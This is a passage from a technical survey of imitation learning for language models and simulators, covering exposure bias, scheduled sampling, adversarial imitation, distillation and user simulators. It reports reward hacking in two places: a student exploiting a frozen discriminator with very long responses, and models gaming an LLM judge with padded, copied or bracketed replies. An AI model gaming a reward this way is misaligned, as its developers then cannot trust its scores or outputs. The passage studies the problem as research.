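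A different kind of algorithm might do better, but under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep *C* constant, even for simple models that predict each token from a weighted sum of known features. The proof doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for which *C* grows with, say, the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces the growth by any fixed factor for models of this kind with only two possible tokens. It learns several tokens at a time, and the computation it needs rises steeply with that number.

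They also suggest two practical improvements to maximum likelihood. The first is to fit several imitators to different parts of the record and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them, which protects against an unlucky sample. Choosing takes little computation when there are few imitators. The second is to mix the teacher's own probabilities into the loss, which removes the dependence on *W*. This works for copying a network but not a person, who cannot supply the probabilities.

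### Scheduled sampling and its wrong target

Another way to prepare an imitator for its own mistakes is to include some of them in its training inputs. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) filled each position in the history at random with either the token that the person wrote or one that the network had generated. In both cases, they trained the network to predict the person's next token. Training began with only human tokens and gradually used more of the network's own.

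The method raised the score of an image-captioning system from 89.5 to 92.1 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, and helped to win a captioning competition in 2015. Using the network's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 49.7. Replacing human tokens with random words, which are unrelated to the network's own mistakes, gave 90.9, so about half of the improvement on this measure may have come from training on corrupted histories of any kind.

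Huszár proved that the scheduled sampling objective is wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a person writes "good morning" half the time and "thank you" the other half. If the trainer replaces the "thank" in "thank you" with a word from the network, that word may be "good". The network is then trained to predict "you" after "good", although the person wrote it after "thank".

When the trainer always replaces the first word, the best prediction after "good" is 50% "morning" and 50% "you". When the trainer replaces it half the time, the best prediction is 75% "morning" and 25% "you". A quarter of the phrases that a fully trained imitator produces are then "good you" or "thank morning". Maximum likelihood would learn both phrases correctly. Huszár suggested that scheduled sampling pushes a network to count its position in the sentence and ignore the words before it. He guessed that scheduled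 sampling had worked in practice because training stopped before the optimum.

*Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's objection but notes that scheduled sampling did make generated sequences more robust, which suggests that maximum likelihood has a real weakness. DAgger avoids the objection by asking the person what they would do after the imitator's mistake. Scheduled sampling doesn't have this answer, so it uses what the person did in a different situation.

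### How much damage exposure bias does to text

Scheduled sampling would have little benefit if text models recovered from their own mistakes. He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), using a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue both human-written passages and its own, then compared the quality of the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human-written passages should have been much better.

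Giving the model its own openings instead of human ones made almost no difference. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human text, the ratio between the two scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. The test could detect damage, since the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10 as the openings got longer when the researchers shuffled the words of the human openings. Even then, the model often went on to write fairly good text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. This is quite unlike the drift into random symbols that Huszár had described.

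BLEU would not show whether a continuation contradicted its opening, so He and colleagues also measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from the correct ones. The error was only about 1% or 2% larger after the model's own openings than after "human" ones. They used another language model as the source of "human" text, because nobody knows how likely a person would be to choose each possible next word in a machine's sentence.

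Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found instead that errors do accumulate and make generated text worse. They also found that perplexity, the usual test of a language model, doesn't capture this. It tests a model only on histories that people wrote.

Their measure, which *DistillLens* (2026) describes in a modified form, adds up the imitator's divergence from its teacher at each token of the imitator's own text, then subtracts the total expected without exposure bias. If the divergence per token is 0.10 nats on the teacher's text and 0.13 on the imitator's, the excess is 30%. The subtraction is needed because the total grows with length even if the imitator gets no worse. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a small model trained to copy a larger one and found that the gap widened as responses got longer.

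These findings are compatible if models recover well from small lapses in style but gradually lose track of what they have written. The openings that He and colleagues used were also short. Neither kind of experiment can measure how far a model drifts from a real person, because both need the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write, which a person cannot give.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long, repetitive tasks, recent language models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve this. Showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that do not depend on earlier turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect does not depend on model size and disappears when models reason before answering.

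An imitator of people may have this tendency partly because it predicts well. A page full of mistakes usually has a careless author, who will make more. A model that makes mistakes by accident can treat them as evidence that the author is careless and so make more, just as the noise mixture continues with noise after a noisy first token.

### Matching the situations as well as the actions

Adversarial training exposes the imitator to its own mistakes without requiring corrections from the person. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) adapted the adversarial game to tasks such as driving or walking. The discriminator receives a situation and the action taken in it, and classifies the pair as coming from the person or the imitator.

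As with text, the trainer turns the discriminator's output into a reward for reinforcement learning. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this output gives an estimate of how much more often the person produces each pair than the imitator does, and that the reward is computed from this estimate.

If the imitator drifts to the edge of the road, the discriminator can detect that the person is rarely in that situation, even if the imitator's steering there is sensible. Reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it also discourages the earlier actions that led to the edge. Behaviour cloning, in contrast, does not take into account where the imitator's actions lead. The drawback of using reinforcement learning is that the imitator must practise in the real world or in a simulator.

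The conversion into a reward depends on the divergence the trainer wants to minimise. The table shows the reward for a pair that the person produces a tenth as often as the imitator, equally often, or ten times as often.

| Divergence | A tenth as often | Equally often | Ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon (Ho and Ermon) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| Reverse KL | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
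| Forward KL | 0.23 | 0 | −23.0 |

The first two reward the imitator for reaching situations that the person reaches more often than it does. The forward KL version heavily penalises this and slightly rewards the imitator for reaching situations more often than the person does. Chirra and colleagues cite an argument that this makes the imitator gradually widen its range of behaviour, covering the person's from the outside in. They also used a language model to invent new reward formulas, and the best outperformed the standard ones on tasks not used in the search.

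Matching situation-action pairs is a weaker test than matching whole runs if the recorded situation omits relevant information. Suppose one driver is cautious for an entire trip and aggressive for the next, while another switches between the two every few seconds. If the recorded situations don't show how the driver behaved earlier, both drivers may produce the same pairs equally often. A discriminator that receives one pair at a time could not tell them apart.

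Ho and Ermon reported large improvements over earlier methods of the same general type. Adversarial imitation has a reputation for working well with few demonstrations, where behaviour cloning suffers from compounding errors. Chirra and colleagues, for example, used ten demonstrations per task. In the simulated walking and reaching tasks, each demonstration lasted 1,000 steps, and they kept every twentieth step, for a total of 500 pairs. Adversarial imitation is also known for unstable training, as are adversarial image generators.

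These demonstrations came from a trained neural network, and Orsini and colleagues compared such demonstrations with human ones in 2021. A network trained for reward is optimized for one goal and its actions depend only on its inputs, whereas a person may hesitate, change their mind or react to something that the record does not include. Success with ten demonstrations from a network is therefore weak evidence that ten from a person would be enough for faithful imitation.

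### Simulated drivers

Traffic simulation tests imitators on real human behaviour. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated road users that behave like real ones, and the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulators against recorded traffic. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a simulator receives a map and about one second of movement, then must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users.

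*ECoSim* (2026) explains that the realism score combines nine features of movement, interaction with others and position on the map. For each feature, such as speed, the score measures how likely the recorded behaviour is under the simulated versions. Higher scores are better, but even a perfect imitator would score below 1, because people's driving is not fully predictable.

Many leading simulators are first trained by next-token prediction, with short movements as the tokens. Some developers then tune the model in closed loop, training it on situations that its own earlier movements produced. Huszár's objection applies here too, because the recorded next movement may not suit a car that has left the recorded path. But a trainer can calculate which movement would bring the car back towards that path, which is much harder to do for a sentence.

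*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation* adds a final stage of reinforcement learning. *RLFTSim* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with the challenge's realism score as the reward. Training then doesn't require a correct movement at each step, but the score is no longer an independent test of the result.

The scores below come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which introduces the simulator CNeVA, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Small differences between the two papers' scores may not mean much, because they come from separate evaluations.

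| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 |
| Self-play: cars learn from rewards by driving among copies of themselves | 0.68 |
| CNeVA, without closed-loop tuning | 0.715 |
| Self-play with a small amount of human data | 0.725 |
| SMART-tiny, an imitator with closed-loop tuning | 0.755 |

Most of the top simulators on the leaderboard are imitators that use closed-loop tuning or movement tokens. CNeVA lags behind them mainly on collisions and leaving the road, which *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* describes as consistent with errors accumulating over the eight-second simulation. Self-play without human data did particularly badly on speed, acceleration and distance to other road users. Adding a small amount of human data improved results on every feature, but adding more made little difference to the overall score.

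SMART-tiny, which was trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest realism score in the self-play comparison, but it collided more often and completed its task less often than the cars trained by self-play with human data. This is possible because the score penalises rare crashes only slightly. If simulated cars crash in 5% of versions and the recorded car did not crash, the recorded behaviour still has a likelihood of about 95% on that feature. Imitator B received the same small penalty for its extra act. A developer who wants to know how often simulated drivers crash has to count the crashes separately.

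## Likelihood and adversarial training compared on text

Adversarial training lets an imitator practise on its own output, so it seemed a natural way to fix exposure bias in text. SeqGAN and several similar systems used it in the late 2010s, but most of their developers measured only sentence quality. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that measuring quality alone was misleading.

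One popular test used artificial text from a small network with fixed random weights. The network assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers scored each imitator by how improbable its sentences were under the network, where lower is better. The best of four published GANs scored 6.91, and an imitator trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.40. But an imitator can score very well by repeating one likely sentence. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the likelihood model's temperature to 0.4, its score improved to 5.50. At 0.001, where it writes practically the same sentence every time, it scored 4.58.

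### A sweep of temperatures

Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the models across a range of temperatures, plotting quality against variety for each one. If one model has higher quality than another at every level of variety, it's the better choice whatever balance the user wants.

"Language GANs Falling Short" compares a text GAN built from improvements in earlier papers with a likelihood model that uses the same code with the adversarial part switched off. The GAN was tuned by trying 300 combinations of settings for each dataset, and the likelihood model by trying a sixth as many. The likelihood model still gave better quality at every level of variety, on both artificial text and sentences from news articles.

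The table shows some of the results on news. BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with real ones, and Self-BLEU-5 measures how much they overlap with each other, so a lower Self-BLEU-5 means more variety.

| | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

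At this temperature, the likelihood model beats LeakGAN and TextGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's sentences are more varied than the likelihood model's but much worse. Only the full temperature sweep shows that the likelihood model also produces better sentences at SeqGAN's level of variety.

The best GANs were trained on likelihood for a long time and then adversarially at a very low learning rate, so adversarial training changed them little. However, the variety of their output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lowering the temperature of a likelihood model has a similar effect and needs no further training.

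Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training on words. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that text models recover from most of their own mistakes. However, the news sentences Caccia and colleagues used had at most 50 tokens, so their result is weak evidence about long letters or conversations.

This result is also more about quality and variety than about fidelity. The likelihood model's BLEU-5 of 0.32 is well above the 0.23 of real news, which means its sentences are more typical of news than real news sentences are. When Caccia and colleagues chose a temperature that matched the real score, many of the model's sentences made little sense. They got consistently good sentences only when BLEU-5 was about twice the real value.

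### A text GAN without likelihood training

The strongest exception from this period is ScratchGAN, which de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) describe in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. It used no likelihood training, though earlier text GANs without it had barely done better than random.

A discriminator that scores only whole sentences gives an untrained generator almost nothing to learn from, because it rejects every sentence. ScratchGAN's discriminator scores the sentence so far after each word, and the generator gets a reward of 2*D* − 1, where *D* is the estimated probability that the words are real. Very large batches made the updates less noisy and brought the biggest improvement. Restricting the discriminator so that it couldn't memorise the training text also helped a lot. Training was stable, and none of 50 runs from different random starting points collapsed.

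To measure whether sentences made sense as a whole, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They fitted one Gaussian to the lists from real sentences and another to the lists from generated sentences, then measured the distance between the two. ScratchGAN did slightly better than a likelihood model on this measure, but its grammar and short-range wording were worse. Its advantage is also less impressive because they had used the same measure to choose their best models.

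ScratchGAN assigns each sentence a computable probability, so its likelihood can be measured too. Its perplexity on held-out news was 154 per word, against 42 for the likelihood model. Its forward KL is therefore higher by log(154/42), or 1.3 nats per word, which is 26 nats over a 20-word sentence.

ScratchGAN's sentences shared fewer long phrases with the training text than the likelihood model's did, which de Masson d'Autume and colleagues took as evidence that ScratchGAN wasn't copying. But its sentences also shared fewer than held-out human sentences did, and a faithful imitator should reuse stock phrases about as often as people do.

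### The return of the discriminator

Researchers returned to discriminators in 2025, this time to train one language model to imitate another, called the teacher. Companies often let customers see a model's text but not its probabilities, so a customer who wants to imitate the model is in much the same position as someone imitating a person. The usual method is maximum likelihood on the teacher's responses. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an adversarial alternative, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

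The discriminator is a copy of the student model with an extra output that gives a whole response a single score. For a prompt with teacher response *y*<sub>T</sub> and student response *y*<sub>S</sub>, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

which is low when the teacher's response scores well above the student's. Training goes as follows:

1. In a warm-up, the student trains by maximum likelihood on one pass through 200,000 teacher responses. The discriminator learns to tell the two models apart at the same time.
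2. The student writes eight responses to each prompt in a batch, and the discriminator scores them.
3. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO subtracts the average score of the eight from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes the responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely.
4. The discriminator trains on the new responses, each paired with the teacher's, and the process returns to step 2 for two more passes through the prompts.

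The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each response by writing its own answer to the prompt and rating both out of ten. The score is the student's percentage of the combined rating, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter student on ordinary chat prompts and on Dolly, a set of instructions outside the training data.

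| | Chat: score | Chat: length (tokens) | Dolly: score | Dolly: length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Likelihood | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

The differences are small in absolute terms. If GPT-4o gave its own answer 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 would correspond to about 8.2 for the student and 52.1 to about 8.7. But GAD scored higher than likelihood training for all five students, and human judges preferred the GAD students' responses more than half the time in nearly every comparison.

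Most of GAD's advantage over likelihood training depended on warming up both the student and the discriminator. With a 7-billion-parameter student, GAD scored 50.8 and likelihood training 49.2. Without the student's warm-up, GAD's score fell to 49.7, because the discriminator could too easily tell the student's responses from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below likelihood training alone.

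Replacing the discriminator with one about twice the student's size lowered the scores a little. A larger discriminator greatly reduced mode collapse in Metz and colleagues' image generators. GPT-4o's ratings couldn't have revealed such a benefit, because rating answers one at a time doesn't show which kinds of answer are missing.

Chi and colleagues also tried training a discriminator first and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator's mistakes (reward hacking). The student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. They saw no such breakdown over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

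### What the discriminator's score estimates

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what GAD's discriminator learns. If *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* is the distribution of the student responses the discriminator trains on, the best possible score is

$$D^*(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

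In the proof, the loss for each pair of responses is lowest when the difference between their scores equals the difference between their log ratios, and a single scoring rule achieves this for every pair.

The theorem connects GAD to the divergences. Using *D*\* as a reward, and leaving out GRPO's rescaling, each update moves the student along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla\log q(y)\right]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

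so an ideal version of GAD lowers the reverse KL. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that rewarding the ratio itself, without the logarithm, gives maximum likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla\log q(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\log q(y)\big]$$

The likelihood reward for an act is the ratio of the person's probability to the student's, and the reverse KL reward is the logarithm of that ratio. An act that the person never performs therefore earns zero under likelihood, only one below the student's average reward of one, but minus infinity under reverse KL. If the person refuses 5% of requests and the student 0.01%, a refusal earns 500 under likelihood but only 6.2 under reverse KL. A student that has to find this reward in its own samples will refuse only once in 10,000 responses. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by training directly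 on the refusals in the person's record.

Ma and colleagues were more concerned with how fast the reward changes. Suppose the teacher gives a good answer 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the latest student does the reverse. The best discriminator scores the good answer log 16, or about 2.77, higher than the bad one. The next update changes the student's rates, which changes the correct scores.

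Their remedy resembles the stored buffer in *Right in the Right Way*. They draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth. If the students whose responses are in the pool gave each answer half the time, the gap in the example shrinks to 2.01. The student still trains only on fresh responses.

The pool also introduces a small bias. If the student matched the teacher exactly while the pool still held the half-and-half responses, the discriminator would score the good answer 0.77 higher and push the student past 80%. The bias fades as the pool refills. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate, but they assume that this bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

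In their experiments, keeping old responses raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD for two students and three judges. Scores were higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had also trained against past versions of their models but found no benefit.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify another problem in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. GRPO compares the student's responses only with each other, but the discriminator's loss depends only on how they compare with the teacher's. They prove that, for a given average student score, this loss is lowest when all the student's responses score the same. When the scores are nearly equal, GRPO divides by a standard deviation close to zero, which magnifies noise. In one full GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a spread in scores less than 0.15 times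 the overall spread.

An added penalty pulls the eight scores in each group towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one, and this improved judged quality. The penalty is an odd choice if the goal is fidelity, because all of an imitator's responses should earn the same score once it matches its target. If the discriminator has to spread those scores out, training will keep changing an imitator that is already perfect.

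### Distillation with a teacher's probabilities

Where the teacher's probabilities are available, a developer doesn't need a discriminator to estimate them. In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher reports its own probabilities at every token. Training then lowers the reverse KL, which splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

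Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens the student has already written. The method removes exposure bias and gives feedback on every token. But like reverse KL, it does little to penalize omissions, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) adds that this is a particular risk where the teacher is uncertain.

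On-policy training and reverse KL are usually used together, so it was unclear which one reduced variety. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) separated them by training a small student to copy larger teachers with each combination of divergence and training text. Reverse KL was the main cause of the lower entropy. Training on the student's own responses raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of reverse KL. A developer could therefore combine on-policy training with forward KL to address exposure bias while losing less variety.

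The evidence from other experiments is more mixed. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons on mathematics in which reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points over forward KL. In one of those settings, it also produced low entropy and much longer responses. According to the survey, student models don't always lose coverage, and reverse KL can raise entropy.

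A person can't supply such probabilities, so to use these methods on a person, a developer could first train a large model on the person's record by maximum likelihood and then distil that model. The distilled model would reproduce the large model's errors.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

A language model can also serve as its own discriminator. In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, a 2024 method, the current model *q*<sub>*k*</sub> responds to prompts for which the trainer already has a response from the target. The next model, *q*, then trains to raise the recorded response *y* relative to the current model's response *y*′, with the loss

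$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{q_k(y)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y')}{q_k(y')}\right)$$

where β controls how far the model moves in each round. This is GAD's discriminator loss with β log(*q*/*q*<sub>*k*</sub>) in place of the discriminator's score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, used this correspondence to prove that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation. They start from an earlier result that, if each round reaches its optimum, the next model is

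$$q_{k+1}(y)\;\propto\;q_k(y)^{1-1/\beta}\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

and show that, for β of at least 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{k+1})\le\left(1-\frac1\beta\right)\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)$$

SPIN is adversarial in form, but it approaches its target in *forward* KL, the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises. Training an imitator against its own output doesn't by itself make it drop behaviour.

In this example, the person answers directly 70% of the time, asks a question 25% and refuses 5%, while the model's rates are 80%, 19% and 1%. With β = 2, the model's refusal rate rises from 1% to 2.3% after one round and 3.4% after two. With β = 0.1, which the theorem doesn't cover, one round trained to its optimum would make the model refuse more than 99.9% of the time, much as training against a frozen discriminator would.

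The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly. It also implies that the game can't improve the model further once it imitates its target perfectly. Consistent with this, the scores of one model with 4 billion parameters stopped improving after about three rounds. However, those scores came from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure how closely the model matches its target.

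Li and colleagues also propose a variant with a bounded reward, proportional to (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*). It trained more steadily than SPIN and usually scored higher. But bounding the reward also limits the penalty for an act the target never performs, which would otherwise be unlimited.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the idea further by collecting the student's responses only once, before any training, and pairing them with the teacher's. After a likelihood warm-up, the student trains on these pairs with a loss like SPIN's. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD. The method matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, so most of GAD's benefit on this measure doesn't need a discriminator that keeps learning.

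Using another model's responses as the bad examples, instead of the student's own, lowered the score by about a point, and using deliberately poor text lowered it by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

A fixed set of old responses has the wrong target, however. By the theorem of Ma and colleagues, the best score for these pairs is log(*p*/*q*<sub>0</sub>), where *q*<sub>0</sub> is the untrained student. If *q*<sub>w</sub> is the student after its warm-up, training to the optimum gives

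$$q(y)\;\propto\;q_w(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the warm-up has already produced a perfect imitator of the person above, the untrained student had the rates of 80%, 19% and 1%, and β is 1. Training to the optimum would then move the refusal rate from the correct 5% to 21%, because the objective keeps pushing the student away from its old responses. In practice, training stops well before that point. But when *SODA* replaced the old responses with fresh ones partway through, judged scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Pushing the student away from its old, weaker responses may therefore improve quality even where it harms imitation.

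### Judged quality and fidelity

Scores from a judge can't establish that one of these students imitates its teacher better than another, because two models can get the same score and write very different things. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before any training, and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9. GAD then raised the student's score to 51.6, further from the teacher's.

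Response lengths are more informative. On chat prompts, the likelihood student's responses were on average 3% shorter than the teacher's, and the GAD student's were 33% longer. On Dolly, the likelihood student's were 2% longer and the GAD student's 77% longer. The original student averaged 322 tokens on chat prompts and the GAD student 439, although Chi and colleagues suggest that GAD keeps the student's original lengths and adds the teacher's style. They limited this drift by choosing a saved version of each student that had a high GPT-4o score and an acceptable length.

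The likelihood student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher. Chi and colleagues describe this as overfitting to local patterns, since the student's text was judged to be of lower quality. That's a reasonable complaint if the goal is a capable assistant, but an imitator should also match the teacher's choice of words, and maximum likelihood came closer on both of these measures.

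The discriminators' accuracy suggests that the imitation was far from complete. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, GAD's discriminator picked out the teacher's response from a fresh pair 89% of the time, averaged over training. With imitator A or B, the best possible discriminator would be right 52.5% of the time. Unless GAD's discriminator had partly memorised the teacher's responses, 89% accuracy means that more than half of the student's responses would have had to change for their frequencies to match the teacher's.

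Variety is harder to assess. Chi and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which a student limited to a single bell curve had to copy a teacher whose outputs, the digits 0 to 9, formed several clusters. The student trained by likelihood spread its outputs over all the digits, while the one trained with GAD concentrated on the digits it could reach. Minimizing reverse KL is expected to cause such concentration when a student is too simple to match its teacher. Chi and colleagues regard the concentration as an advantage for language models, and it may be one when any good answer will do.

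They sampled both kinds of student at a temperature of 0.8. The earlier results with text GANs raise the question of whether a lower temperature would have given the likelihood student the same gain. Ma and colleagues had every model choose its most likely token at each step, and GAD still led likelihood training by between 0.1 and 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. Narrower sampling therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage, but this test doesn't measure variety, because each model gives one fixed answer per prompt.

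A human target would widen the gap between quality and fidelity. GPT-5-Chat writes polished, helpful answers, so a student that becomes more helpful will often also become more like it. But people write curt replies, misread questions and give up halfway. An imitator of such a person should score poorly with a judge of helpfulness, and training that raises its score would make it less faithful.

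## Likelihood and judge rewards compared on real people's conversations

Helpfulness ratings are poor for training a model to imitate someone who writes curt replies or gives up halfway, but a judge can also rate how closely a reply resembles the person's own. Two studies that trained language models on such ratings seem to disagree. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, January 2026) reported that judge training failed completely and likelihood training worked. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that a judge's reward worked better than likelihood.

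### A judge of similarity

Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short two-person conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. They split each training conversation at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next turn. The examples don't describe the speakers, so a model trained on them learns what people in general would say.

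They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to maximize either a judge's reward or the log-probability of the real reply, each with and without a reasoning trace. The judge, another copy of the same model, gave a reply up to one point for meaning the same as the real one and up to one point for including all its information. Log-probability training without a trace is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With a trace, it raises the lower bound described earlier for reasoning traces.

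| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Log-probability, no trace | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with trace | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no trace | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with trace | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without a trace and 1.8 with one, but the models assigned the real replies a lower probability than before training. The models had learned to exploit the judge by writing very long replies, repeating recent turns word for word, asking needless questions and putting several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but others appeared.

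The penalty described earlier for traces that settle on one reply may explain some of the drop to −10.2, but it doesn't affect the zero win rates.

For the win rates, two annotators each compared 100 replies per model with the real ones and chose the more appropriate, with ties allowed. Judging by the percentages, ties seem to have counted as half a win. If so, the trace made a difference of five judgments in 200, which is well within chance. The gain of 0.48 nats in log-probability is better evidence for traces. On long proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such gain over supervised training, but turns in everyday conversation are much shorter.

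### A judge of who wrote the reply

Wang and colleagues trained simulators of particular people. Their chat data came from PRISM, a set of conversations between language models and 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Their Reddit data came from 14 discussion forums. For each person, the simulator received a few earlier conversations or threads and a short description of the person's habits, which another model had written from that history. Training had two stages:

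1. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained by maximum likelihood on real replies. Each came with a reasoning trace that the same model had written after seeing the reply.
2. The simulator wrote four replies to each new conversation. A much larger model, with 397 billion parameters, compared each one with the real reply without knowing which was which. GRPO then made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

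The judge rated each pair from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulator's reply is definitely the human one), with 4 meaning undecided. It considered what each reply responded to, what the writer wanted and how well the style fitted the person, and it marked replies down for faults such as sounding like an assistant. In one pair, a person who usually wrote in lower case had asked "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge rated the pair 3, mainly because of the simulator's capital letter and question mark.

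For comparison, they trained one simulator on a similarity reward and another on a log-probability reward adapted from Gandhi and colleagues. They then recruited 360 people online. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies they thought the user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the simulator's reply, with 95% confidence intervals. Each figure comes from 600 judgments about 100 users.

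| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (first stage only) | 49% ± 6.1 | 41% ± 4.5 |
| Similarity reward | 50% ± 5.5 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| Indistinguishability reward | 57% ± 5.0 | 50% ± 5.1 |

To test the differences, they compared two simulators' win rates user by user, then calculated how often randomly swapping the two would give an average difference at least as large as the observed one. In chat, the indistinguishability reward beat supervised training (*p* = 0.044) and the similarity reward (*p* = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat supervised training (*p* = 0.0095) but did not differ detectably from the similarity reward (*p* = 0.61). A strict correction for four comparisons would require *p* below 0.0125, which only the Reddit result against supervised training meets.

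### Why a win rate of 57% is too high

A perfect imitator would win half the time. If the simulator's reply and the real one come from the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so no rater can favour either source, however skilled or biased. A win rate of 57% therefore shows a difference between the simulator and the users, just as 43% would. At 57%, someone could correctly identify the human reply 57% of the time by always choosing the one raters rejected.

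The win rate also gives a minimum size for the difference. Suppose a share δ of the simulator's replies would have to change for its frequencies to match the users'. In a share (1 − δ)² of the pairs, both replies come from the part that the two distributions have in common, and the simulator wins half of these. Even if it wins all the other pairs,

$$\text{win rate}\;\le\;1-\tfrac12(1-\delta)^2$$

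At 57%, at least 7% of the replies would have to change. At 52%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the minimum is 2%. The same reasoning applies to losses, so at the supervised simulator's 41% on Reddit, at least 9% of its replies would have to change.

A rate near 50% does not show that the simulator is faithful, because raters may miss differences or their preferences may cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they used for automatic testing, identified the real reply at least as accurately as human raters in most conditions.

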